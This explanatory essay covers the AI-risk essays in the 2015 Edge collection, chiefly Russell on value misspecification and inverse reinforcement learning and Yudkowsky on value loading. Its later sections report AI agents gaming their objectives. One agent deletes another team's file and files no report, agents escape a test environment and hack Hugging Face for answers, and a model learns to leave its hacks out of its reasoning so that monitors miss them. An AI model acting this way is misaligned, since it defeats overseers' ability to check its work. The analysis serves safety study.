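# Risk-concerned contributions to the 2015 Edge question on thinking machines

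## The 2015 Edge question and the contributors who saw a catastrophic risk

In January 2015, the website Edge published *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, a collection of 186 short replies to that question. Contributors included physicists, psychologists, philosophers, journalists, artists and computer scientists, and most of them did not regard artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity. A small group of AI researchers and physicists, with a few allies, disagreed. They wrote that machines more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that researchers ought to start working on the problem well before anyone could build such a machine.

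### Edge and its annual question

Edge grew out of a failed art project. The artist James Lee Byars wanted to shut the 100 most brilliant minds in the world in a room and have them ask one another the questions they were asking themselves. According to Nieman Reports, Byars contacted all 100, and 70 of them hung up. About a decade later his friend John Brockman, a literary agent, revived the idea as a discussion group called the Reality Club, which went online in 1997 under the name Edge. In *The World Question Center* (1998), the first of the site's annual rounds, Brockman credited Byars with inspiring it. According to the Long Now Foundation, the rounds have produced more than 100 essays a year since then. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" (2006) and "What will change everything?" (2009).

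Brockman chose whom to invite, and many of the respondents were his close friends, according to Sheizaf Rafaeli, an Israeli internet researcher who took part in 2015. The psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed in a column about the question that Brockman was her agent. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how common any view was among experts, but its arguments are still of interest.

Brockman opened the 2015 prompt with the dangers of AI, writing that the 1980s debates about whether computers can "really" think had led to new conversations about how to deal with AIs that many people believed were actually arriving. He took the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. He linked it to "existential risks", which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss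 of humanity's potential, and to *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. He also named the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned a few weeks earlier that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

Brockman then changed direction, asking whether AIs would expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government an AI would choose for people, and whether its society would be the same as ours. He also asked contributors to leave out science fiction and Alan Turing. Somebody could answer this prompt fully and in good faith without mentioning safety, so a reply that does not mention the risk is weak evidence that its writer had considered and dismissed it.

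The 186 replies come to about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 words each, but their lengths vary widely. The physicist Freeman Dyson sent three sentences, and the artist Katinka Matson sent a picture. The Marginalian (2015) counted 192 thinkers, more than the number of replies, partly because a few replies have two or three authors. Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, mentioned that the contributors wrote without seeing one another's answers.

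Brockman edited the replies into a 541-page book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, published later in 2015. Many of the essays have different titles in the book. For example, *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions. Scientists And Technologists Are No Exception* on the website became *We Need to Do Our Homework*. The most useful short guide to the book is MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, which excerpts the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI, and it had a stake in the debate.

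### Nine contributors who meet the test

In this report, a risk-concerned contributor is someone who said in their Edge reply both that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that this calls for work in advance. They need not have believed that such AI was close, and some of the most worried contributors thought it was probably a long way off.

Among the AI researchers, the physicists and the people who worked closely with them, nine replies pass, some more easily than others. Three are by AI researchers:

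- Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, advised both MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In his reply on Edge he warned of "species-ending problems" if machines more capable than humans pursue the wrong objectives. He asked for research on value alignment, his term for making a machine's objective match human values.
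- Steve Omohundro, a scientist at Self-Aware Systems and also a MIRI adviser, expected self-improving systems to resist shutdown and to gather resources in harmful ways unless designers build in human values. Omohundro's *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015) is milder than the other two replies: he does not mention extinction, and he denies that such systems must be impossible to control. But he does think that goals of destroying other agents are easy to specify, and he wants computing infrastructure that engineers can prove secure.
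- Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow and co-founder of MIRI, reasoned that if a very powerful agent exists, what it wants is probably what will happen. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, wrote that nobody had a full solution to making it want good outcomes, even in principle, and that people might have to get it right the first time.

Four are by physicists:

- Max Tegmark of MIT was president of the newly formed Future of Life Institute and a CSER adviser. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) Tegmark called the arrival of thinking machines the most important event in human history, possibly the worst, and said the time to prepare was now.
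- Anthony Aguirre, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, was a co-founder of the same institute. Aguirre (2015), in *The Odds On AI*, gave artificial general intelligence (AI that can form abstract concepts from experience, plan with them and act on the results) only about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and 10% within thirty. He was "deeply pessimistic" about what would follow by default if it did arrive, and wanted researchers to think hard about lowering the odds of disaster on the way.
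- Frank Wilczek, also of MIT, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2004. His fear was specific. Armed forces want machines that are alert to threats and good at fighting, and in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) he argued that those values, gone slightly wrong, become paranoia and aggression. On the second half of the test he is thin: he asked researchers for "careful restraint and tact" and proposed no programme of work.
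- Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, co-founded CSER. He is the weakest fit of the nine. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, imagined a "hyper-computer" that gets into the internet, manipulates the rest of the world and treats humans as an encumbrance, and he sided with those who want guidelines for the field already. Most of his essay, though, looks billions of years ahead to a culture of machines, and he wrote about that prospect with more wonder than dread.

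The last two contributors are neither AI researchers nor physicists by trade, but they worked closely with both:

- Nick Bostrom, professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute there, had published the book *Superintelligence* the year before. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015) he wrote that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He asked for people and money to go into the control problem, which is the problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than people does what they intend. He also allowed that some easy solution might turn up.
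- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a funder of safety research, co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, took as his model a report called LA-602, in which Manhattan Project scientists worked out, six months before the first nuclear test, whether a detonation could burn up the atmosphere. He thought AI needed at least as much care.

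At least eight of these nine people had a formal tie to an organisation that existed wholly or partly to study such dangers. MIRI listed 32 essays by computing professionals, and the four writers on that list who clearly pass the test, Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, are the four whom MIRI identified as its own advisers or staff. The writers also drew on one another's work. Russell credited the argument to Omohundro and Bostrom. Yudkowsky took the name of his problem from Bostrom and an analogy from Russell, and pointed readers to the research priorities of Tegmark's institute. Tallinn also praised the institute, and Bostrom mentioned a first large meeting on a technical agenda for AI safety, due to take place just before his reply appeared.

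Membership in these groups does not make the arguments worse, since people who think a danger is serious tend to join or found groups that work on it. Membership also did not determine what people wrote. CSER counted George Church and Alison Gopnik among its advisers too, and Church wrote about rights for artificial intelligences while Gopnik wrote about how far machines lag behind small children. The nine writers could not see each other's drafts, but their replies are not independent judgements, because they came from roughly the same conversation, which had been going on for some years.

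### The borderline essays

Six more replies meet part of the test.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, by then part of Google, and were trying to build general AI themselves. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), they accepted something like the second half of the test but not the first. They wrote that they had long argued that everyone should take safety and ethics very seriously, and that the benefits of AI depend on applying it with care. They attributed the "doomsday images" in the media partly to Hollywood and said that the reality was less extreme. They expected human-level AI to take a generation of talented researchers, which would give the field "some time" to come to grips with the safety questions. Their call for care seems sincere, but they named no catastrophe and did not say what the care was supposed to prevent.

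Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, is harder to classify. He wrote about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as machines design better machines, which then do the same. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, quoted Good's passage in his own Edge reply and disagreed with it. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) conceded that nobody can rule out such an explosion, but argued that it could not happen by accident, because it would require a system that repeats four particular steps. He asked engineers to limit the autonomy and resources that automated designers can pass on to what they design.

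Dietterich acknowledged a danger and asked for a precaution, but his confidence keeps him outside the group. He rejected the usual talk of existential risk as inaccurate, and he thought the safeguard was easy in practice, something engineers do every day when they test new devices. Bostrom, by contrast, thought recent work had shown that control was harder than one might have supposed, and Yudkowsky thought the core of the problem was "extremely unsolved".

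Joshua Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, spent most of *Manipulators and Manipulanda* (2015) on how a machine's body would shape its thinking. At the end he said that the danger from machines would correlate exactly with how much leeway people give them in fulfilling the goals set for them. In his examples, a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt will be useful and will destroy jobs, one told to teach a displaced worker will create jobs, and one told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" will teach people a great deal about the varieties of thinking but probably leave them very little time to enjoy what they learn. He expected researchers to discover eventually how to build all three, which easily meets the first half of the test. On the second half, he said only that the choice "is up to us all", which seems to assume that the builders would know which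 of the three they were building and could decline to build the last. The nine mostly deny this. Yudkowsky, for example, worries about nice people who do not know how to make nice AIs.

The physicist Garrett Lisi also saw a danger in thinking machines but largely welcomed them. In *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* (*I, for one, welcome our machine overlords* in the book, according to Wellcome Collection's record), he compared future machines to corporations, which he called sociopaths that have nevertheless done much good. He expected machines to take over more and more corporate decisions until they run the world, and he thought people would be better off for it, "at least for a while". He worried more about governments because they write their own laws and compete by means that include murder and warfare. He thought a superintelligence at the head of a state could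 go "very, very badly".

Lisi then described Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. He called the scenario unlikely but terrifying, and remarked that people who urge caution or try to align AI with human purposes are putting themselves at risk. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. Taken literally, the argument favors building AI faster, and it does not support safety work on any reading.

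Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, accepted much of what the nine believed about capability. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) saw no fundamental barrier to human-like AI and expected later systems to become "self-perfecting" and to outperform human minds in every respect, though not instantly. He thought every large organisation would have to build them or face extinction. He also agreed that intelligence does not bring motives with it, but he located the danger in whoever supplies the motives, which "at least initially" would be the companies, governments and groups that own the machines. He argued that AI makes a company with a harmful business model more harmful. He therefore called for work on the institutions through which society governs itself, produces things and shares them out. His argument has a gap, because he did not say where the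 motives would come from later on, the period that most concerned the risk-concerned contributors.

W. Daniel Hillis, a physicist and computer scientist who co-founded the company Applied Invention, comes nearest to passing. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) he predicted thinking machines that are ambitious, hungry for power and able to design still smarter machines. He said they will be powerful enough to hurt people and will not always act in people's interests. Putting human values into them is, he wrote, a hard design problem, and the most important one "in all of time". Read generously, this meets both halves of the test, but his main comparison, which like Lisi's is with corporations and governments, leaves some doubt. People designed these institutions to serve the common good, and although they developed goals of their own, they still feed seven billion people. Hillis expected thinking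 machines to be "like that, only more so", and left open whether the long-term result would be good on balance. He never quite said whether he feared machines that would serve people imperfectly or machines that would wipe them out.

### Utility and expected utility

The three AI researchers on the roster all described machines in terms from economics and decision theory. With only 700 words, they explained these terms briefly or not at all. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that a machine can rank outcomes by how well they meet its goal. Yudkowsky described it as an agent's goals, preferences or ends, distinct from the agent's beliefs about the world. A machine seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the action, and adding up the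 results.

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest total utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Omohundro traced the theory to the work of John von Neumann and others in the 1940s. He noted that the exact calculation takes a lot of computing power, so real AI systems approximate it with what they have.

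Suppose the designers of a delivery robot give 10 points to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives. By road, the robot has a 60% chance of being on time and a 40% chance of being late, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. A short cut across a frozen lake has a 90% chance of getting it there on time and a 10% chance of sending it through the ice, for an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot takes the lake. If the designers had scored the loss of the robot and its parcel at −50 instead of 0, the same forecasts and equally sound arithmetic would give the lake 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and the robot would take the road.

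## Stuart Russell on maximizing the wrong objective

In the frozen-lake example, the robot's forecasts and arithmetic were equally good both times. It changed its route only because the designers changed the score for losing the robot. Stuart Russell's Edge essay is about where such scores come from and what happens if they are wrong while the forecasts and arithmetic keep improving.

### A field that takes its objectives as given

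People often say that AI aims at machines that maximize expected utility. In his reply on Edge, Russell called this not quite right. The field builds machines that maximize the expectation of a utility function that somebody has given them. In symbols, the machine chooses

a* = argmax over a in A of Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

As before, the sum is the expected utility of an action a, where P(s | a) is the probability of an outcome s given a, and U(s) is the utility of s. A is the set of actions open to the machine, and "argmax" selects a*, the action in A with the largest sum.

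Most AI research improves the machine's estimate of P or its search through A. Russell's examples were perception, game-tree search (working through possible moves and replies) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. None of this work improves U. Russell thought AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the objective from outside.

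Russell's central distinction is therefore between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. A machine becomes better at making decisions when it forecasts more accurately or searches further ahead, but it makes better decisions only if U is also close to what people want. His example was a machine whose sole goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. It might invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips, but its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". Giving a machine an objective that differs from what people want is called value misspecification.

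Russell also criticized an excuse he had heard from colleagues, that the AI system's decisions were great, the utility function was wrong, and the system was not to blame. He pointed out that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. If he is right, an intelligent system should learn values too, and AI researchers cannot leave the question of values to the customer.

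Russell's alarm depends on the remaining premise, that the gap between U and human values matters more as machines grow more capable, but the essay does little to support it. He gave the premise one sentence and later conceded that researchers did not yet understand how much more damage small errors in values cause as decision-making improves.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

Russell had said more about it two months earlier, in November 2014, when Edge published a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, and invited replies. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) described the fear of AI as a religious idea expressed in technical terms. He thought the danger lay in actuators, the parts of a system that act on the physical world. He argued that a swarm of cheap assassination drones is equally deadly whether teenagers or an algorithm direct it, so worrying about the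 algorithm is a distraction.

Russell replied with a short comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". "Moonshine" was the physicist Ernest Rutherford's word for atomic power. Russell agreed that there were plenty of bad arguments, such as those that rely on Moore's law (the steady growth of computing power) or on machines suddenly becoming conscious and evil. But he thought many of the other commenters were answering those and ignoring a better one. That argument requires only a machine that is very good at choosing actions that score well on the function its designer wrote, even if the machine is neither conscious nor malicious. Human values are very hard to specify, so that function is unlikely to match them exactly. He added that a capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with its task.

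Russell then argued that when a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

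The comment is also a fair answer to Lanier. Russell's system does harm that nobody wants, unlike teenagers who use drones to do harm deliberately. Guarding the actuators is also harder than it sounds, because for a machine on the internet they include billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure.

A delivery robot illustrates the point about variables. Let c be the clearance it keeps from pedestrians, from 0 to 2 metres. Passing closer saves time, so the robot delivers 10 + 5(2 − c) parcels an hour, which is 10 at 2 metres and 20 at 0 metres. It is scored only on parcels per hour. Each 10 centimetres of clearance it gives up adds half a parcel an hour, and the score has no penalty for passing close, so the optimum is c = 0, where the robot brushes against people's legs.

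Russell's claim needs the word "often." If clearance had no effect on speed, the robot's objective would not favor one distance over another. A system pushes a neglected variable to an extreme when doing so improves something its objective measures.

Suppose that people like getting parcels but dislike near misses, and that the service's value to them is the number of parcels minus 5(2 − c)².

| Clearance in metres | Parcels per hour (the robot's score) | Value to people |
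|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

A clumsy robot that cannot safely steer closer than 1.5 metres ends up, by luck, at the distance that suits people best. Engineers then improve the steering. At 1 metre, people are no better off than at the most cautious setting, and at 0 the service is worth nothing to them, although the robot's score has doubled. A company that tracked only deliveries would see steady progress throughout. This illustrates Russell's last premise, because the objective was wrong from the start but the error mattered only once the robot improved.

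The example depends on how much people dislike being brushed past. If their dislike were only (2 − c)², without the 5, then brushing past them would be the best policy for everyone (16 points against 10 at full clearance), and leaving c out of the objective would do no harm. So a misspecified objective is not always harmful, but it does harm when the missing variable matters enough and the machine can exploit it.

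Designers who notice the problem can require 1.5 metres of clearance. The robot will then keep exactly 1.5 metres and save time in other ways, perhaps by blocking wheelchair ramps or driving loudly at night. The designers can add rules against those too, but they can't know when the list of rules is complete.

### Learning what people want by watching them

Russell proposed having the machine learn the list instead of having people write it. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour.

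In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer follow-up to the Edge essay, Russell explains that a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the immediate reward for passing from state s to state s′ by action a. The utility of a state is the expected total of the rewards that follow from it. For somebody in a garden, smelling a rose brings a positive reward and pricking a finger a negative one, but the utility of being in the garden also depends on later events, such as a wedding or a long prison sentence. Very short reward functions can produce complicated behaviour. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, and all the strategy follows from that. A short reward function may therefore also be a good explanation of complicated behaviour that a machine has observed.

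Russell's example was a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. It learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns how desirable tea is "in all circumstances". One way to learn this is to start with several candidate reward functions, work out what somebody with each of them would do, and give more weight to those that correctly predict the owner's behavior. If one candidate has the owner valuing coffee every day and another only on working days, the robot needs to see what the owner does on a Saturday to tell them apart.

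On Edge, Russell wrote that the robot learns to play its part in a joint problem in which human values are what counts. It should not end up wanting coffee itself. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he said the most common misunderstanding of his work was that he wanted to install one ideal value system of his own design. He used "values" as economists do, for how desirable anything is to somebody, "from pizza to paradise", rather than for a moral code.

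But people do not always act on their values. Russell admits in his Edge essay that they are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and he later gave chess as an example. One player usually loses, but not on purpose. A robot that took every move as a sign of what the player wanted would conclude that the loser had been trying to lose.

Even noise-free data on a person's behaviour may not show a robot what the person wants. Behaviour depends both on a reward function R and on how the person chooses actions given R, and the robot sees only the behaviour. Somebody who perfectly maximizes R acts the same as somebody who perfectly minimizes −R, because the action with the highest R has the lowest −R. Nobody believes people are perfect minimizers, but more plausible pairs of explanations cause the same difficulty. A man who smokes every day and says he wants to stop may enjoy smoking and be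 saying what his family wants to hear, or he may care more about his health and have a weak will. If both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation the robot can observe, more observation will not help it choose between them.

Even if people were perfectly rational, their behaviour would leave some ambiguity about their reward function. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever anyone does. A learning algorithm needs outside assumptions about which reward functions are likely and how people go wrong. Russell thought that robots could learn from irrational people only with much better cognitive models of them. Modelling people's errors works well for chess, because everyone knows the players' goal and a lost game is evidence about skill. In most of life, nobody has written the goal down, so a psychologist who wants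 to measure people's errors must first assume something about their aims.

Lanier made another relevant objection in his talk, though he directed it at recommendation engines. He complained that they learn from people whose choices earlier recommendations have already shaped, so nobody can tell where measurement ends and manipulation begins. A household robot would have the same problem, since an owner who drinks whatever it serves will soon appear to like it. Russell's follow-up dealt with the crude version, in which a machine alters people to make them easier to please. He proposed defining the machine's task by the person's original reward function, so the machine gains nothing by changing the person. That removes the incentive, but after years of living with someone, the robot still has to work out what that person's original preferences were.

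### From watching to asking

*AI and Uncertainty* traces Russell's approach to the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal when it struck him that machines should work with people towards goals that are complicated and keep changing. A version of this idea is the last of the five reasons for optimism in his Edge essay. Russell wrote that if a machine had a very broad range of beliefs about what people might value and was averse to risk, it would talk with people at length and explore their literature and history to find out what they wanted before it did anything serious.

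In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel turned the idea into a formal model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a game with two players, a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, at least in the sense of acting on it, but may be unable to write it down. The robot does not know the function, but its payoff is the human's reward. Both therefore do poorly if the robot only watches. A person who stops to show the robot where the spare coffee beans are teaches it more than one who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, and a robot that asks about the button with the steam symbol learns more than one that stands by.

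Uncertainty about the objective helps only if the machine can reduce it. Russell noted that a machine that is unsure of the reward function, and has no way of learning more, should act as if the average of the candidates were the true one. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee and a 40% chance that the owner wants tea. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one −10. If the robot cannot ask, it makes coffee, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it can ask, and annoying the owner with the question subtracts 1 point, it asks, because the expected value rises to 10 − 1 = 9.

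By the same arithmetic, this protection ends once the robot is more than 95% sure. Serving coffee without asking is then worth more than 9 points, so the robot stops asking, whether or not it has good grounds for its confidence. Higher stakes make it more careful. If the wrong drink would lose 1,000 points because of an allergy, the robot keeps asking until it is about 99.9% sure. But then it has to know that allergies are serious, which is itself a fact about what people care about. A "very broad" range of beliefs doesn't help if the truth lies outside it. Asking also takes people's time, which gives companies a reason to sell machines that ask fewer questions.

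Russell and his colleagues proved that a machine of this kind benefits the person it works for in some simple cases, including one about whether a robot will let people switch it off. The proofs rest on assumptions that Russell called reasonable "if not strictly true". His book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the programme to general readers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) described much of the book as familiar to anyone who had followed the subject, but singled out the chapter on Russell's research as one of three worth discussing.

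### Training signals that miss their target

Developers have not built today's leading AI systems the way Russell recommended. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, scoring it on things like passing software tests. They don't give the finished model a utility function, so the premise of the Edge essay fits the training process better than the model. The score is still a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can learn to raise it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

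In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published test results for leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. One agent, assigned to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. As with the delivery robot, the objective was incomplete, because it counted free space but not other people's work.

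A more serious case came in July. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

The evidence is mixed on whether such failures grow with capability, as Russell's argument predicts. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned exploitative shortcuts. As the models became more capable, they took these shortcuts more often, even while improving at the real task, and the shortcuts carried over to new tasks. In Gray Swan's test, though, some of the most capable public models did best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra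 took shortcuts in 0.8% of scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Both results can be right. More capability seems to make a flawed signal easier to exploit, but developers can also repair the signal or train against the shortcuts they have found. The low scores support Russell's opponents because they suggest that ordinary engineering can greatly reduce the problem. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts no tester has thought of, which correspond most closely to Russell's missing variables.

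Training can also teach a model to hide its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google had analysed an existing training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

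If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. Someone monitoring for cheating by counting suspicious words would have reported that it had fallen by more than half, when silent cheating had roughly quadrupled.

The training signal depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and the model evidently found it easier to learn to write less about a shortcut than to stop using it. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less, but not that it caused the additional hacks, since reinforcement learning may produce those without such pressure. The run was also small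 and was not part of any model Google released. Google could spot the effect because it could judge the solutions without relying on the model's account of them. Russell's worry is most serious when people have no independent way to judge the results.

InternetUA reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This result also bears on Russell's open question about small errors. He had imagined a powerful optimizer exploiting a small flaw in its objective, whereas in these models, which were far from superintelligent, bad behaviour spread from one kind to others.

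### Are values as learnable as other facts?

Besides describing a machine that asks before it acts, Russell gave four reasons on Edge to think value alignment was achievable. Nearly twelve years later, they can be checked, at least in part.

Russell expected economic incentives to help, because household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values before anyone would buy them. In a follow-up, he imagined a robot that cooks the family cat for dinner and puts the whole domestic robot industry out of business. Such incentives have worked unevenly. All the companies in Gray Swan's test sell to customers who would rather not have an agent that cheats, yet the worst cheating rate was nearly 80 times the best. Customers also punish only the failures they can see, so companies have less reason to fix shortcuts that go unnoticed. And the market corrects mistakes after they happen,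 which works for errors like the robot's but would not help with the species-ending errors Russell also wrote about.

Russell also thought that machines could share what they learn about values, to the extent that people have them in common. Sharing has turned out to be technically easy, since a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, though any mistakes are copied too. The condition about common values is harder to satisfy. Russell later wrote that robots would have to mediate between people who want different things and somehow filter out the preferences of evil people. He suggested a test borrowed from Kant, by which a reward function that gives no weight to other people's well-being is inconsistent, because if everyone had one, nobody would get much reward. The test might exclude the sadist, but it does not determine how to divide anything among the people who remain.

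Russell's prediction about data has held up best. He pointed to the enormous record of what people do and, more importantly, of what they think about what other people do. He compared this to customary international law, which counts what states habitually do only if they do it out of a sense of obligation. The comparison is clever because attitudes partly solve the problem of irrational behaviour. A record of smoking does not show whether smokers want to smoke, but what they write about it is some evidence, though imperfect, since people also write to impress or to excuse themselves.

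Language models learn from this kind of record, and it appears to shape how they behave. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from the combination of predicting text and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning and the other stages of training contributed less. The researchers presented this as an informal update and warned that some of their automatic graders probably raised many false alarms. If the finding holds, much of a model's conduct comes from imitation, which is closer to what Russell had in mind than a hand-written score.

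The boldest of his reasons was that learning human values "does not seem intrinsically harder" than learning how the rest of the world works. Language models support this claim for everyday cases. No current model needs a special rule or a hand-written utility function to predict that a family would object to eating its cat. Models learn this from the same text from which they learn chemistry and geography.

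But a model can know what people want without acting on it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguished a model that misses a harm from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead, and noted that the two need different safeguards. The agent that deleted the shared file could be either, depending on whether it understood that the other team needed the file. The Gemini run is clearer because, early in training, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks in its own reasoning. Anthropic also cautioned that written reasoning is not always a faithful record of what drives a model, but it is hard to attribute these hacks to ignorance of what the developers wanted.

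In Russell's design, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, whatever they turn out to be, so it is supposed to act on everything it learns about them. A language model learns about human preferences mostly from text, and later training determines how much of that knowledge it acts on. Russell was largely right that machines could learn what people value, but he expected this to solve more of the problem than it has.

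Everyday cases are also the easy ones. An experiment can show that a model is wrong about chemistry, but the only check on its view of what people value is what they do and say, and the example of the smoker shows how little that can settle. We cannot tell from agreement about the cat what a model would do where people disagree with one another, or where most of them are making a mistake they would regret if they understood it.

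## Why greater intelligence would not supply good goals

Yudkowsky wrote his Edge essay largely to explain why he disagreed with the many people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to act on what it learns about human values without any special design like Russell's. They think such a machine would surely notice that turning the planet into paper clips is stupid.

Yudkowsky opened with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. More powerful minds have larger effects, so Yudkowsky thought most of what is at stake in AI lies with superintelligence. He did not claim that it was coming soon, and he thought the date mattered less than his critics supposed. He borrowed an analogy from Russell: if aliens sent a radio message that they would arrive in sixty years, nobody, least of all anyone with children, would dismiss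 it on the grounds that sixty years is a long time.

Yudkowsky thought the most important issue within that subject was the value loading problem of getting a superintelligence to want good outcomes. A commenter on *Superintelligence 20*, a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, separated three tasks: working out what people want, stating it formally, and making the machine motivated by it. Only the last is value loading. Yudkowsky argued first that somebody has to do this work, because greater intelligence would not by itself give a machine good goals, and then that it is likely to be hard.

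### One set of beliefs, two sets of goals

Yudkowsky and Wilczek both drew on the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers on morals describe how the world is and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. Yudkowsky restated this gap in terms of decision theory, writing that an agent's utility function contains information that is not in its beliefs about the world. Two agents can therefore agree on every fact, and on the likely result of every action, and still want opposite things.

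Yudkowsky's example was a choice between two futures a hundred million years from now. In future A, a great variety of strange and mostly happy intelligences share an intergalactic civilization. In future B, most of the available matter has become paper clips. If a mind preferred A to B, he would trace its reasoning back to the point where that preference came in, then describe a slightly different mind that computes the opposite preference at that point. If the first mind objected that paper clips are pointless, he would do the same with its dislike of pointless things.

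A small change could give the delivery robot from the frozen-lake example the opposite goal. Suppose a saboteur subtracts each of its scores from 10, so that a parcel delivered on time is now worth 0, a late one 6 and one that never arrives 10. The robot's forecasts would not change, but it may now stay in the depot because undelivered parcels score highest.

| Action | Expected score, original robot | Expected score, reversed robot |
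|---|---|---|
| Cross the lake | 9 | 1 |
| Take the road | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 10 |

The original robot crosses the lake and the reversed one stays at home. The reversed robot is right about the ice, the road and what its customers would like. Better forecasts would only make it more effective at avoiding deliveries.

For an agent built this way, with beliefs separate from scores, the conclusion is close to true by definition. Omohundro stated the assumption outright in answer to people who thought that intelligent systems would somehow be ethical automatically. In a rational system, he wrote, goals are "completely separable" from the reasoning and from the models of the world. He therefore worried that somebody could take a beneficial system and redeploy it with harmful goals. Yudkowsky worried less about this kind of misuse than about well-meaning builders.

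Goals may be harder to separate from intelligence in real machines. Nobody can reverse a language model's goals by editing three numbers, although further training can change what it does.

### Possible minds and likely minds

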